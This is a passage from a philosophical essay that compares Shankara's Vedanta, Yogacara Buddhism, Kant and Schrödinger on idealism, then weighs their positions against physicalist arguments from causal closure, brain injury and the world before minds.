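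Shankara also presents the Yogacara philosophers with a dilemma about the storehouse consciousness. If it lasts only a moment, it can't hold traces of the past, and if it is permanent, they have given up their doctrine that everything is momentary. They can reply that it is momentary but still preserves the past, because each trace, or "seed", produces another like it before disappearing.

His other original argument, according to Ingalls, concerns what makes us aware of our ideas. Shankara, in the *Vedanta Sutras* commentary, develops it as a debate:

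1. The Buddhist says that an idea reveals itself, as a lamp does, and needs nothing else to light it up.
2. Shankara answers that a lamp makes nothing visible unless someone is there to see it. Ideas without a knower would be like a thousand lamps burning inside a rock.
3. The Buddhist objects that the knower would then need another knower, and so on without end.
4. Shankara replies that the self that witnesses our ideas is self-evident, so the series stops there.
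5. The Buddhist says that this is his own theory in different words.
6. Shankara denies it, because the Buddhist's ideas are many and pass away, while the self is one and permanent.

The last reply doesn't settle the disagreement. If the self can be evident without a further witness, Shankara has to explain why an idea can't be. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that each person has a witness, not that everyone has the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śaṅkara* notes that Shankara didn't think reasoning alone could prove that everything is one, and that he accepted this on the authority of the Upanishads. Schrödinger had no scripture that his readers would accept as authoritative.

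Some scholars present Yogacara as much closer to Vedanta on this question. Das Gupta (1928), in *Philosophy of Vasubandhu in Vimsatika and Trimsika*, calls the two "surprisingly similar" and attributes to Vasubandhu a permanent pure consciousness that underlies all change. His evidence is Sthiramati's commentary on the *Thirty Verses*, which describes what an awakened person reaches as permanent. But "permanent" could refer to the fact that experience never contains a real subject or object, rather than to a mind. Das Gupta's reading is also hard to reconcile with the many separate mind-streams in the *Twenty Verses*, which he himself describes.

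### Shankara's defence of external objects

Shankara also rejected the Yogacara claim that there are no external objects. He argued that when people perceive a post or a wall, they are conscious of the post or wall and not just of perceiving it. He compared someone who denies this to a man who enjoys a meal while insisting that he isn't eating.

Yogacara philosophers can agree that things seem external. Dignaga wrote that an object inside awareness appears "like something external". Shankara uses this phrase against them, arguing that nothing could seem external if nobody had ever known anything external. Nobody says that a man looks like the son of a barren woman, he points out, because there is no such son for him to resemble.

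Shankara's argument is clever, but something can look like a thing that doesn't exist, or even one that couldn't. One of M. C. Escher's prints looks like a staircase that climbs forever in a closed loop. We understand it because we know ordinary stairs, so the question is whether someone could form the idea of an external thing from experience alone. A wall looks external partly because it looks some distance from my body, and a Yogacara philosopher can say that the wall, the body and the distance all belong to my experience. Shankara's argument shows at most that we must experience things as outside our bodies, not that they exist outside all minds.

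Kant makes a very similar argument in a footnote to his Refutation of Idealism. Even to imagine something as external, he argues, we must already have an outer sense, a capacity to perceive things in space. But he wants to prove only that we perceive things outside us in space, and he still counts those things as appearances. This conclusion is weaker than Shankara's, and the argument comes closer to establishing it.

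The Yogacara philosopher can answer that external things are impossible, as the argument against atoms was supposed to show, so things must only seem external. Shankara replies that we find out what is possible by perception and other means of knowledge, not by "idle dilemmas" about atoms. This is sensible, because an argument that implies there can't be any posts probably has a false premise. But although we perceive that there is a post, we don't perceive what it ultimately consists of, so a realist idealist could accept everything we perceive about it.

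Shankara argues that we learn on waking that what we dreamed didn't happen, but we never learn that a post we see when awake isn't there. Kant complains that the idealists he opposes have no satisfactory way to tell dreams from truth. His own test is whether experiences fit together under laws. It is better than Shankara's because it doesn't require us to know that there will be no further awakening. But Vasubandhu could use it too, since experiences can fit together whether or not there are external objects.

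Ramanuja, in his commentary on the *Vedanta Sutras*, adds that if all cognitions lack real content, so does the inference by which the Buddhist tries to prove this. This would be a serious problem if a cognition needed an external object to be correct, but people can do arithmetic correctly without supposing that numbers are external things.

Shankara's best argument concerns the seeds, which he calls mental impressions. He objects that impressions differ only because people perceived different things, so a series of impressions without a beginning just postpones the explanation forever. Leibniz later made a similar point about a book that scribes have always copied from earlier copies. We can explain each copy by the one before it, but not why a book with these contents exists at all. Yogacara philosophers can reply that a physical universe without a beginning would raise the same question.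 That is true, but Shankara has still shown that they need more than earlier impressions to explain why people experience posts and walls.

Shankara ends by turning from argument to insult. In Thibaut's *Brahma Sutras (Shankaracharya)*, an English translation from 1890, he compares Buddhist doctrine to the walls of a well dug in sand and says that the Buddha either talked incoherently or hated all living beings and wanted to confuse them.

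### Whether Shankara contradicted himself

Shankara's defense of external objects is odd because he also taught that the world is like a magic trick or a dream. *Śaṅkara's philosophy of dreaming* examines how he himself used dreams to argue that waking objects are consciousness alone. Bhaskara accused Shankara's school of clinging to Buddhist doctrine.

Shankara avoids an outright contradiction by distinguishing two levels of reality. Posts exist at the everyday level, where they don't depend on anyone's individual mind, but only *brahman* exists at the ultimate level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with his example of a clay pot, which is less real than the clay because the clay exists before the pot is made and after it is broken. Scholars disagree about how unreal this makes the pot. Vaidya (2026) has defended the view that Shankara is an illusionist about everything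 except pure consciousness, but notes that Neil Dalal stresses the world's dependence on *brahman*.

Ingalls bases his explanation on Shankara's remark that nobody can deny the world of ordinary experience without discovering some other truth. Shankara thought that he had discovered one and the Buddhists had not. He began with *brahman* and concluded that the world must be less than real, whereas in his view they began by taking the world apart and had no other truth to replace it. This clears him of hypocrisy, but it also means that he objected more to how Yogacara reached its conclusions than to the conclusions themselves. Ingalls himself thinks that, as pure metaphysics, the two systems hardly differ.

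Kant also accepts ordinary objects at one level and at another denies that they exist in themselves, but unlike Shankara he doesn't claim to know what is ultimately real.

Vedanta, the tradition Schrödinger relied on, had rejected Yogacara for reasons that also count against Schrödinger. He writes that experience gives us no clue that the world is anything besides our representation, while Shankara thinks we get such a clue whenever we perceive an object, such as a post.

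### Schopenhauer as the link

Schrödinger's ideas resemble Kant's partly because he learned about both Kant and the Upanishads from Schopenhauer. European readers had already linked the two. Latten, drawing on work by Douglas Berger, reports that Anquetil-Duperron, who translated the Upanishads into Latin, believed they were compatible with Kant's idealism, and that this belief guided Schopenhauer's reading of them. According to Ryan's *Schopenhauer on idealism, Indian and European* (2015), Schopenhauer credited the sages of ancient India with the basic insight of idealism but thought Kant was the first to give it a proper philosophical defence.

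Schopenhauer changed Kant's philosophy in two ways that brought it closer to Vedanta. He claimed that we do know the thing in itself, because each of us is aware of it from within as will. He also argued that there can't be many things in themselves, since we can count things as many only if they differ in space or time. Schrödinger's question of how to understand the many thinking individuals in space and time belongs to this tradition.

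Kant would have rejected both changes. Even if space and time don't apply to things in themselves, it doesn't follow that there is only one such thing. They might differ in some other way, or it might make no sense to count them. So Schrödinger is partly relying on Schopenhauer's revision of Kant when he treats Kant and the Upanishads as supporting similar conclusions.

Yogacara played no comparable part. Kant could not have read the Sanskrit text of Vasubandhu's *Twenty Verses*, which was first published in Paris in 1925, the year Schrödinger wrote his early essay. Schrödinger took his idea of a universal self from Vedanta, though he also read about Buddhism, and Latten notes that he named Lafcadio Hearn, who wrote about Zen, as an influence.

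### Reading Yogacara through Kant

Several twentieth-century scholars nevertheless used Kant to interpret Buddhist philosophy. In *Buddhist Logic* (1930–32), the Russian scholar Fyodor Stcherbatsky compared Kant's things in themselves to the momentary particulars that Dharmakirti counts as the only fully real things. T. R. V. Murti compared Madhyamaka arguments with Kant's in *The Central Philosophy of Buddhism* (1955). In *The Yogacara Idealism* (1962), his student Ashok Kumar Chatterjee presented Yogacara as an absolute idealism in which a single pure consciousness wrongly takes its own contents for objects.

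Stcherbatsky was right that Dharmakirti, like Kant, separates what the senses provide from what concepts add. But Dharmakirti's particulars, unlike Kant's things in themselves, exist in time, have effects, and are what we perceive before we apply concepts. Chatterjee's single consciousness is closer to Shankara's view than to that of Xuanzang, who accepted many minds.

Critics have objected to the whole approach. Thomas Kochumuttom argued in *A Buddhist Doctrine of Experience* (1982) that early Yogacara texts describe many real beings with distorted experiences, not one absolute mind. He is right that the texts describe many minds, but his view that Vasubandhu accepted things outside those minds is much harder to defend. Andrew Tuck argued in 1990 that Western scholars had repeatedly read the philosophy of their own time into Nagarjuna's work.

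Kant and the Yogacara philosophers also disagree about concepts. Kant holds that we can experience objects and make true judgements about them only because we combine our sensations under concepts. Yogacara philosophers hold that conceptual thought makes us mistake experience for a subject facing an object, and that people can learn to stop making this mistake.

Garfield (2009), in *Western idealism through Indian eyes*, reads Berkeley, Kant and Schopenhauer through Yogacara. A Yogacara reader could ask Kant why space and time must be permanent forms of human experience rather than deep habits that training might undo. Kant could reply that we can't conceive of any other forms, but a Yogacara philosopher would expect this of anyone who still had the habit.

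## Where the three positions differ from physicalism

Kant, the Yogacara philosophers and Schrödinger all accept that trees burn, water freezes at 0°C and a blow to the head can knock someone out. They expect the same instrument readings as physicalists, so no known experiment distinguishes their positions from physicalism. They also don't expect wishing to change the world. *Idealist implications of contemporary science* points out that hardly any idealist has believed that wanting an empty glass to be full could fill it.

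Experiments on consciousness also leave the dispute open. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two leading theories about which brain activity goes with consciousness. The team recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at faces, letters and other images, and each theory conflicted with some of the results. One of the theories comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who, as Chalmers notes, also claims that only consciousness has intrinsic existence. But the experiment tested predictions about where and when the brain is active, and idealists and physicalists can agree about those.

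The physicist Eugene Wigner once proposed that consciousness causes quantum systems to settle into definite states. If it did, ordinary physics would be incomplete, but philosophers usually count this proposal as a form of dualism, and none of the three positions includes it. Buddhists believe in rebirth, and good evidence that children remember earlier lives would count against most kinds of physicalism. No controlled experiment has produced such evidence, and the thesis of mere representation could be true without rebirth.

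Each of the three positions rejects physicalism for a different reason:

- Kant denies that anything in space exists independently of our way of experiencing it. Physical facts then depend partly on us, so they can't be what everything else depends on. He doesn't add that everything is mental.
- The Yogacara philosophers, on the idealist reading, deny that there is any matter outside mind-streams. The philosopher Mark Siderits summarises their view in his lecture slides (Siderits, in *Buddhist Physicalism II*) as the claim that only consciousness is ultimately real.
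- Schrödinger denies that the world is one thing and our experience of it another. In his view, there is no separate physical world for minds to depend on.

### The conceivability argument and the explanatory gap

Chalmers remembers hearing that philosophers start as materialists, become dualists and then panpsychists, and end up as idealists. The best-known argument for leaving materialism is one he made famous in the 1990s. It concerns zombies, imaginary beings who are physically just like us but have no experiences:

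1. We can conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours but contains only zombies.
2. If we can conceive of something without any hidden contradiction, it is possible.
3. A zombie world is therefore possible.
4. If physicalism were true, the physical facts would guarantee that people are conscious, and a zombie world would be impossible.
5. Physicalism is therefore false.

A related argument starts from what the philosopher Joseph Levine called the explanatory gap in 1983:

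1. A good physical explanation lets us see why something had to happen. Once we know how water molecules move, we can see why water flows.
2. Nobody can see why a certain pattern of firing in the visual cortex has to go with an experience of green, rather than red or nothing at all.
3. Our physical explanations therefore leave something out.

Levine himself concluded only that there is a gap in our understanding, and not that consciousness is non-physical.

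Many physicalists deny that everything we can conceive of is possible. Someone who knew no chemistry could conceive of water without hydrogen, but that is impossible because water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Saul Kripke answered that this person is really conceiving of some other liquid that looks and tastes like water. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

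Physicalists reply that we can think about one brain process in two ways, by having it and by studying it. These ways of thinking are so different that we would find zombies conceivable even if physicalism were true. This is a good account of why the gap might exist in a physical world, but it doesn't close it. Illusionists try to remove the gap by denying that experiences have the felt qualities they seem to have. They must then explain why experiences seem to have those qualities.

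The conceivability argument is of limited use to the three positions. Kant wouldn't accept that everything we can conceive is possible. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he notes that the idea of two straight lines enclosing a figure contains no contradiction, though no such figure can exist in space. The problem for the Yogacara philosophers and Schrödinger is that if physical things consist of experience, a world physically identical to ours must contain experience, so a zombie world is impossible. They would have to say, as some physicalists do, that we only seem to conceive of one.

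Defenders of the three positions can still appeal to the explanatory gap, because they don't have to derive experience from something that has none. But the gap supports dualism equally well, and it doesn't help explain why experience is so orderly.

### Structure and what has it

Another argument against physicalism concerns the limits of physics. Physicists describe mass, for instance, by how strongly a thing resists acceleration and attracts other things. The argument runs roughly as follows:

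1. Physicists describe what things do and how they are related, which we can call their structure.
2. Something must have this structure.
3. Experience is the only thing we know directly, and not just through its effects and relations.
4. Experience may therefore be what has the structure.

Chalmers thinks this could combine the best of dualism and physicalism. If mass is at bottom a kind of experience, then experience has the effects that physicists attribute to mass, and it has them without interfering with physics.

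Some physicalists answer that structure is all there is. Others accept that something has the structure but see no reason to think that this something is experience, just as someone who has tasted only one fruit has no reason to conclude that every fruit tastes the same. The argument makes realist idealism a reasonable hypothesis, but doesn't show that it is more likely than the view that the underlying nature is unknown and non-mental.

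Kant accepts that we know matter only through its relations, but he denies that we know our own minds as they are in themselves. So he can't use introspection to fill in what physicists leave out.

*Idealist implications of contemporary science* examines another argument, which the psychologist Donald Hoffman bases on evolution. Too much water can harm an animal as much as too little, so the animal may do better to perceive how useful an amount is than how much there is. According to a mathematical result from Hoffman and his colleagues, perception that tracks usefulness generally drives accurate perception to extinction in such cases. They conclude that objects in space are like icons on a computer screen, which help us use the computer but look nothing like its circuits.

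This supports a view like Kant's, on which we don't know what lies behind appearances, better than it supports idealism. Hoffman's group say the theory is not an argument for idealism. The theory is also hard to state without assuming that animals, water and natural selection really exist, even though they are icons according to the theory.

### Dharmakirti against the materialists

Dharmakirti argued against the Carvakas, Indian materialists who compared consciousness to the power to intoxicate that grain acquires when it ferments. He had a religious reason to answer them, because he based the Buddha's authority partly on compassion developed over many lives. If consciousness depends on the body, nobody's compassion can outlast their body. Hayes (1993), in *Dharmakīrti on punarbhava*, adds that materialism would make Buddhist practice pointless, because everyone would escape rebirth by dying.

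Dharmakirti's main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever arises needs an earlier thing of its own kind as well as other conditions. An oak needs an acorn as well as soil.
2. Consciousness is different in kind from the material elements of the body. Compassion, for example, doesn't go with any particular physical feature.
3. Each moment of consciousness therefore needs an earlier moment of consciousness.
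4. The first moment of consciousness in a new body must therefore come from an earlier life.

Dharmakirti denies that the body could be enough to produce consciousness, though not that it contributes. *The Buddhist Philosophy of Universal Flux* presents a later defence of this conclusion, which works by elimination. The first consciousness in an embryo can't be uncaused, because something that needed no cause would always exist. It also can't come from an eternal being such as God, or from matter, so it must come from another series of conscious events.

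The weakest step is the claim that things arise only from their own kind. Living cells consist of molecules that are not alive, and biologists explain what cells do without adding a further ingredient. According to Coseru's *Consciousness and Causality*, the Carvakas made a similar reply, holding that a new property can emerge when matter is organised in the right way. They also pointed out that an embryo without eyes can't see, and that different kinds of body go with different kinds of consciousness. Compassion also depends on the body more than Dharmakirti thought. People with frontotemporal dementia, a disease of the front and sides of the brain, often lose much of their concern for others.

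Dharmakirti could answer that experience, unlike life, is more than what cells do. That is a fair reply, but it makes his argument depend on the explanatory gap, and a gap in our understanding doesn't show that experience must come from earlier experience.

Dharmakirti's other arguments are weaker. He says that people who lose a sense can still think, whereas a disturbed mind, as in a panic, changes how the senses work. Hayes objects that thought might have its own organ, which some Buddhist schools identified as the heart. Coseru suggests that Dharmakirti would have welcomed evidence from patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. But the damage in these patients is usually in the brainstem and the cortex still works, so their cases don't show that consciousness can survive without a brain.

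Dharmakirti also asks why a corpse isn't alive, since it contains the same elements as a living body. If the materialist blames disease, Dharmakirti replies that the disease ends with death, so the dead person should revive. He adds that the materialist can't say all damage is permanent, because medicine can reverse a fever. Hayes notes that this argument shows at most that materialism is compatible with something false, not that materialism implies it. Physicians can now sometimes restart a heart within minutes, but without blood the brain soon suffers damage that nobody can reverse.

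Coseru defends Dharmakirti partly with the example of a mirage. Someone who learns that the water ahead is a mirage still sees water but stops walking towards it. Coseru thinks this counts against a strictly physical account of what causes experience and action. A physicalist can reply that vision and belief depend on partly separate brain processes, so one can change without the other.

Even if Dharmakirti were right, he would have shown only that minds need earlier minds, which a dualist can accept. He needs his separate arguments about perception to reach the Yogacara conclusion that no matter exists outside minds.

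### Whether a Buddhist can be a physicalist

In his 2025 book *Buddhist Physicalism?*, Siderits asks whether Buddhists could accept physicalism after all. According to Chadha and Nichols (2026), in *Questioning the grounds for Buddhist Physicalism*, his case runs roughly as follows:

1. Only things without parts are ultimately real. A chariot, for example, is just a useful way of talking about wheels, an axle and a pole.
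2. A conscious experience has parts. A painful experience consists of a pain and a consciousness of it.
3. Conscious experiences are therefore not ultimately real, but only useful fictions.
4. Physicalists therefore don't have to find a place for them in ultimate reality.

Siderits also draws on cognitive science. In the slides for another lecture, *Buddhist Physicalism III*, he describes consciousness as reducible, something we posit in a useful theory, and present only some of the time.

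Chadha and Nichols reply that before he wrote the *Twenty Verses*, Vasubandhu used a different test of reality from the one in the first premise. In his *Commentary on the Treasury of the Abhidharma*, he rejected the self because it has no effects, not because it has parts. On this test, a painful experience can be real even if it is composite, because it has effects. They also object that Buddhism aims to end suffering, and if suffering isn't real, there is nothing to end. It is then hard to see why Buddhists should bother to show that there is no self.

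Siderits can say that suffering is conventionally real and that this is enough to make it worth ending. But if he is right that composites aren't ultimately real, then brains aren't either, because they also have parts. And if a painful experience divides into a pain and a consciousness of it, both parts might still be mental. He needs a separate reason to think that the simplest things are physical.

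A reviewer in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle agrees that Buddhists can be materialists but doesn't think they have to deny that consciousness is real. Temperature is real even though it consists in the motion of molecules, and experience could be real in the same way. This form of Buddhist physicalism avoids the problem about suffering, though the explanatory gap remains. Adopting it would also change the doctrine of Yogacara, which keeps consciousness and rejects matter.

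### Kant on materialism and spiritualism

Kant rejected both materialism and spiritualism, the view that the soul is an immaterial substance. In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. The "I" that thinks is single and has no parts.
2. Everything in space has parts.
3. Matter therefore can't explain what I am as a thinking subject.
4. But I never perceive the "I" as a lasting thing, so I can't know that it is an immaterial substance.
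5. Neither materialism nor spiritualism can therefore explain what I am.

Kant's case against spiritualism is much stronger than his case against materialism. He allows elsewhere that many things acting together might produce a thought, so a brain with billions of cells could be what thinks. If his account of space is right, matter is only an appearance, which gives him a better reason to reject materialism, but a physicalist doesn't accept that account.

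Kant also suggests that mind and matter may have the same unknown ground. Whatever appears to us as a body might, in itself, be a subject of thoughts. We could then say, as people ordinarily do, that human beings think, rather than that souls think inside them. We would no longer need to explain how a mind can act on a body, because the two would differ only in how they appear.

Kant's suggestion resembles dual-aspect monism, but he offers it as a possibility, not something we can know. It is consistent with everything neuroscientists have found. But it doesn't help predict which bodies think, so it can't compete with physicalism as an explanation.

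### Physical effects and physical causes

The main argument for physicalism concerns what minds do. Someone with a toothache puts a hand to their jaw:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Toothaches and other experiences cause physical events, such as movements of the hand.
3. These movements don't have two separate sufficient causes.
4. Experiences are therefore physical events.

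Philosophers call the first premise the causal closure of the physical. In *Consciousness, Physicalism, and the Problem of Mental Causation*, Coseru explains it as the claim that only physical and biochemical processes in the brain can have causal powers. The evidence for it is good. Physiologists can trace a movement back from muscle to nerve to brain, and they have never found a point where cells fire without the usual electrical and chemical causes.

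The argument is a serious problem for dualists, but an idealist can accept all of it. The argument shows that a toothache is a brain event, but that doesn't make brain events non-mental. They might be fundamentally mental, as the idealist thinks everything is.

Kant accepts causal closure for appearances. He holds that every change in matter has an outer cause, and in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he says that with enough knowledge we could predict a person's conduct as surely as an eclipse. He denies only that this chain of causes exists in itself. This answers the argument from closure, but Kant also believes that people may be free in themselves, outside time, and he can't explain how such freedom affects conduct that earlier events already determine.

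Yogacara philosophers can say that the chain from tooth to hand is a series of representations produced by mental causes. Those causes must then have exactly the same effects as nerves and muscles would, even in people who have never heard of nerves.

Schrödinger's position is more awkward. He agrees with Spinoza that thoughts can't change anything in the physical world, which he calls the "world of energy", but he never reconciled this with our responsibility for what we do. He could reconcile them by saying that the toothache and the brain event are one thing, but he says that sensations don't belong to the world of energy, which seems to rule this out.

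### Injury and anaesthesia

Damage to a small area on the underside of the brain can take away a person's experience of colour. They still see the tree, but in shades of grey, and some can no longer even imagine its green. A general anaesthetic seems to stop experience altogether. Physicalists argue from such cases:

1. Injuries, drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain change consciousness in specific ways.
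2. As far as anyone knows, a person's experience never changes without some change in their brain.
3. The simplest explanation is that experience consists in brain activity.

Dualists can say that the brain causes experience. Idealists hold that the brain depends on mind, so they have to explain why it has so much control over the mind.

Kant can answer that the brain is an appearance. Because the laws of nature connect all appearances, he should expect events in the brain to accompany changes in a person's moods and perceptions. In 1796 he wrote an afterword to a book by the anatomist Samuel Soemmerring, who placed the organ of the soul in the fluid of the brain's cavities. Kant took the anatomy seriously but said that the soul can't have a place in space, because we are aware of it only through inner sense. *Idealist implications of contemporary science* argues similarly that neuroscientists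 who think we perceive only a model constructed by the brain must accept that the brain they see in a scanner is also part of the model.

Kant's reply is consistent and doesn't require him to deny any medical finding. But it explains why laws connect brains and experience only to the extent that it explains why there are laws at all.

Yogacara philosophers can say that anaesthesia stops the six ordinary kinds of consciousness while the storehouse continues, and that the drug is a representation and representations affect one another. The hardest case for them is carbon monoxide, which has no colour or smell and can kill a sleeping family although nobody has perceived it or meant any harm. The storehouse would have to represent a leak that nobody knows about and respond to it exactly as blood responds to the gas.

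Schrödinger concluded that consciousness accompanies the bodily processes involved in learning, in nerve cells and perhaps in all living matter. He argued that we are conscious of what is new and lose awareness of what we have practised. For example, people walk to work while thinking about something else, until they find the road closed and have to choose another way. He also tells of a mathematician who went upstairs during a party to change his collar and was later found in bed with the lights off, because taking off the collar had set off his whole bedtime routine.

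Schrödinger was right that practice makes many actions less conscious. But a person can be conscious of a toothache for days without learning anything from it. His theory linking consciousness to learning is also about when consciousness occurs rather than what it is, so a physicalist could accept it.

In the epilogue to *What Is Life?*, Schrödinger argues that if a hypnotist erased all of a person's memories, the person would not have died. This suggests that someone can survive without their memories. It doesn't show that anyone can be conscious without a working brain, since the person's brain is still alive.

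Kastrup (2017), in *On the Plausibility of Idealism*, gives a fuller reply in defence of a single universal mind. He argues that a drug's effect on experience doesn't show that the drug is non-mental, since thoughts disrupt emotions and are still mental. The drug may be how another part of the universal mind looks to us when it disrupts our experience. He also doubts that anaesthesia removes experience, because people who wake from it can say only that they don't remember any, and people sometimes recall a dream hours after they thought they had slept without dreaming.

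There is some support for this. In a 2017 study led by the anaesthetist Robert Sanders, 12 of 260 patients squeezed a hand on command shortly after receiving a general anaesthetic. But the other 248 didn't respond, and a failure of memory can't explain why someone who is awake sees no green. Kastrup's more general reply, about disruption, shows that brain injury doesn't refute idealism. But a physicalist can use what is known about cells to predict which injuries will remove colour vision and which will remove speech, while Kastrup gets the same predictions only by assuming that the universal mind has the same structure.

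### The world before minds

Geologists have found zircon crystals in Western Australia that are about 4.4 billion years old. They can date them because uranium decays into lead at a known rate. The oldest widely accepted signs of life are only about 3.5 billion years old. This gives physicalists a simple argument:

1. The Earth existed long before there were any animals.
2. There were no minds before there were animals.
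3. The Earth therefore existed when there were no minds.
4. Something that exists when there are no minds can't depend on them.

The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux developed a more careful version in *After Finitude* (2006). He calls things like an ancient isotope or the light of a very old star "arche-fossils", because they are evidence of a time before life. His target is the view that we can know the world only in relation to thought, which he traces to Kant. People who hold this view can accept that the Earth formed 4.5 billion years ago, but they have to add "for us". Meillassoux objects that the addition changes the meaning of the geologist's claim. The geologist means that the Earth formed when nothing appeared to anyone, not that its formation now appears to us as something ancient.

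Kant accepted that the world existed long before anyone could see it. In 1755 he proposed that the solar system formed from scattered matter. He later held that past events are real if causal laws connect them with what we perceive now. The uranium and lead in a zircon provide this kind of connection. On this view, saying that the crystal formed 4.4 billion years ago means that a complete account of experience would include its forming then.

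Meillassoux replies that the time before life differs from an empty room today. Someone could walk into the room, but nobody existed who could have watched the Earth form. If Kant's defenders say that the conditions of experience are not events in time, Meillassoux answers that those conditions still require a living body, and living bodies came into existence in time.

This last answer is less decisive than he thinks. We can use recent concepts to describe the distant past. Some dinosaurs were twelve metres long, for example, though nobody used metres before the 1790s. But Kant's claim goes beyond how we describe things. On the readings that make a crystal depend on our experience for its existence, the ancient crystal would never have existed if no minds had ever evolved. This is not a contradiction, but it is very hard to believe. On Langton's and Allais's readings, the thing that appears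 as a crystal exists anyway, so the argument is much weaker against them.

Yogacara philosophers can deny that there was ever a time without minds. They believe that mind-streams have no beginning and that beings in other worlds can support a world before anyone lives in it. This answers the argument as stated, since animals on Earth would not be the earliest minds. But the case for beginningless minds rests mainly on Dharmakirti's claim that consciousness can come only from consciousness. Astronomers have found no sign of minds in the early universe, when it was too hot for atoms to form. Buddhists can reply that some minds have no bodies, but then no observation could support or refute the claim.

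Schrödinger asks whether the world before brains would have been "a performance to empty stalls". He writes that such a world would not have existed for anybody and therefore, properly speaking, would not have existed. This doesn't follow, because actors can still speak their lines without an audience. To reach his conclusion, he needs his claim that the world is nothing besides our representation, and with that claim the example adds nothing to the argument.

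Traits that evolve for one use often acquire others. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. So it is not as strange as Schrödinger thinks that consciousness should depend on an organ that evolved to help animals survive.

Kastrup says the argument begs the question because it assumes that consciousness began with living things. He is right that fossils can show only when bodies appeared. If the universe has a mind without a nervous system, geologists wouldn't find traces of when it began. But physicalists can reply that every mind we have evidence for belongs to an animal, so it is reasonable to suppose that minds began with animals unless we find a reason to think otherwise.

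### One world as the simplest explanation

Physicalists can also turn the explanatory objection into an argument for their own view, because one external world seems to be the simplest explanation of why people's experiences fit together. But dualists and realist idealists believe in such a world too, so physicalists must also show that the world isn't made of experience and that experience itself is physical.

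Kant's unknown source of sensations and the influence between minds described in Yogacara could each explain why different people's perceptions agree, but only if that source or influence had a structure that matches the one physicalists find in space.

In *What Is Life?*, Schrödinger appeals to simplicity against those who believe in a world behind experience. He says they believe that a real tree outside the window sends one image into my mind and another into yours, which makes three trees. He calls this a ghost story and says there is obviously only one tree. But a physicalist can agree that there is only one tree, because the two images are no more trees than two photographs of a tree are. Schrödinger's version has fewer things in it, but it loses the explanation of why I see the north side of the tree and you see the south.

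Kastrup makes the better case for idealism on grounds of simplicity. We already know that experience exists, so he thinks it is safer to suppose that there is more of it than to add a new kind of thing. He compares this to supposing that the Earth continues beyond the horizon, and compares physicalism to adding a second, shadowy Earth. But people have sailed past the horizon and found more Earth, while nobody has found an experience that didn't belong to an animal. Physicalists can also reply that experience is itself physical, so they too need only one kind of thing. If they are right, neither view is simpler on this count. Physicalism still faces the explanatory gap, and Kastrup still lacks independent evidence for a mind beyond living bodies.
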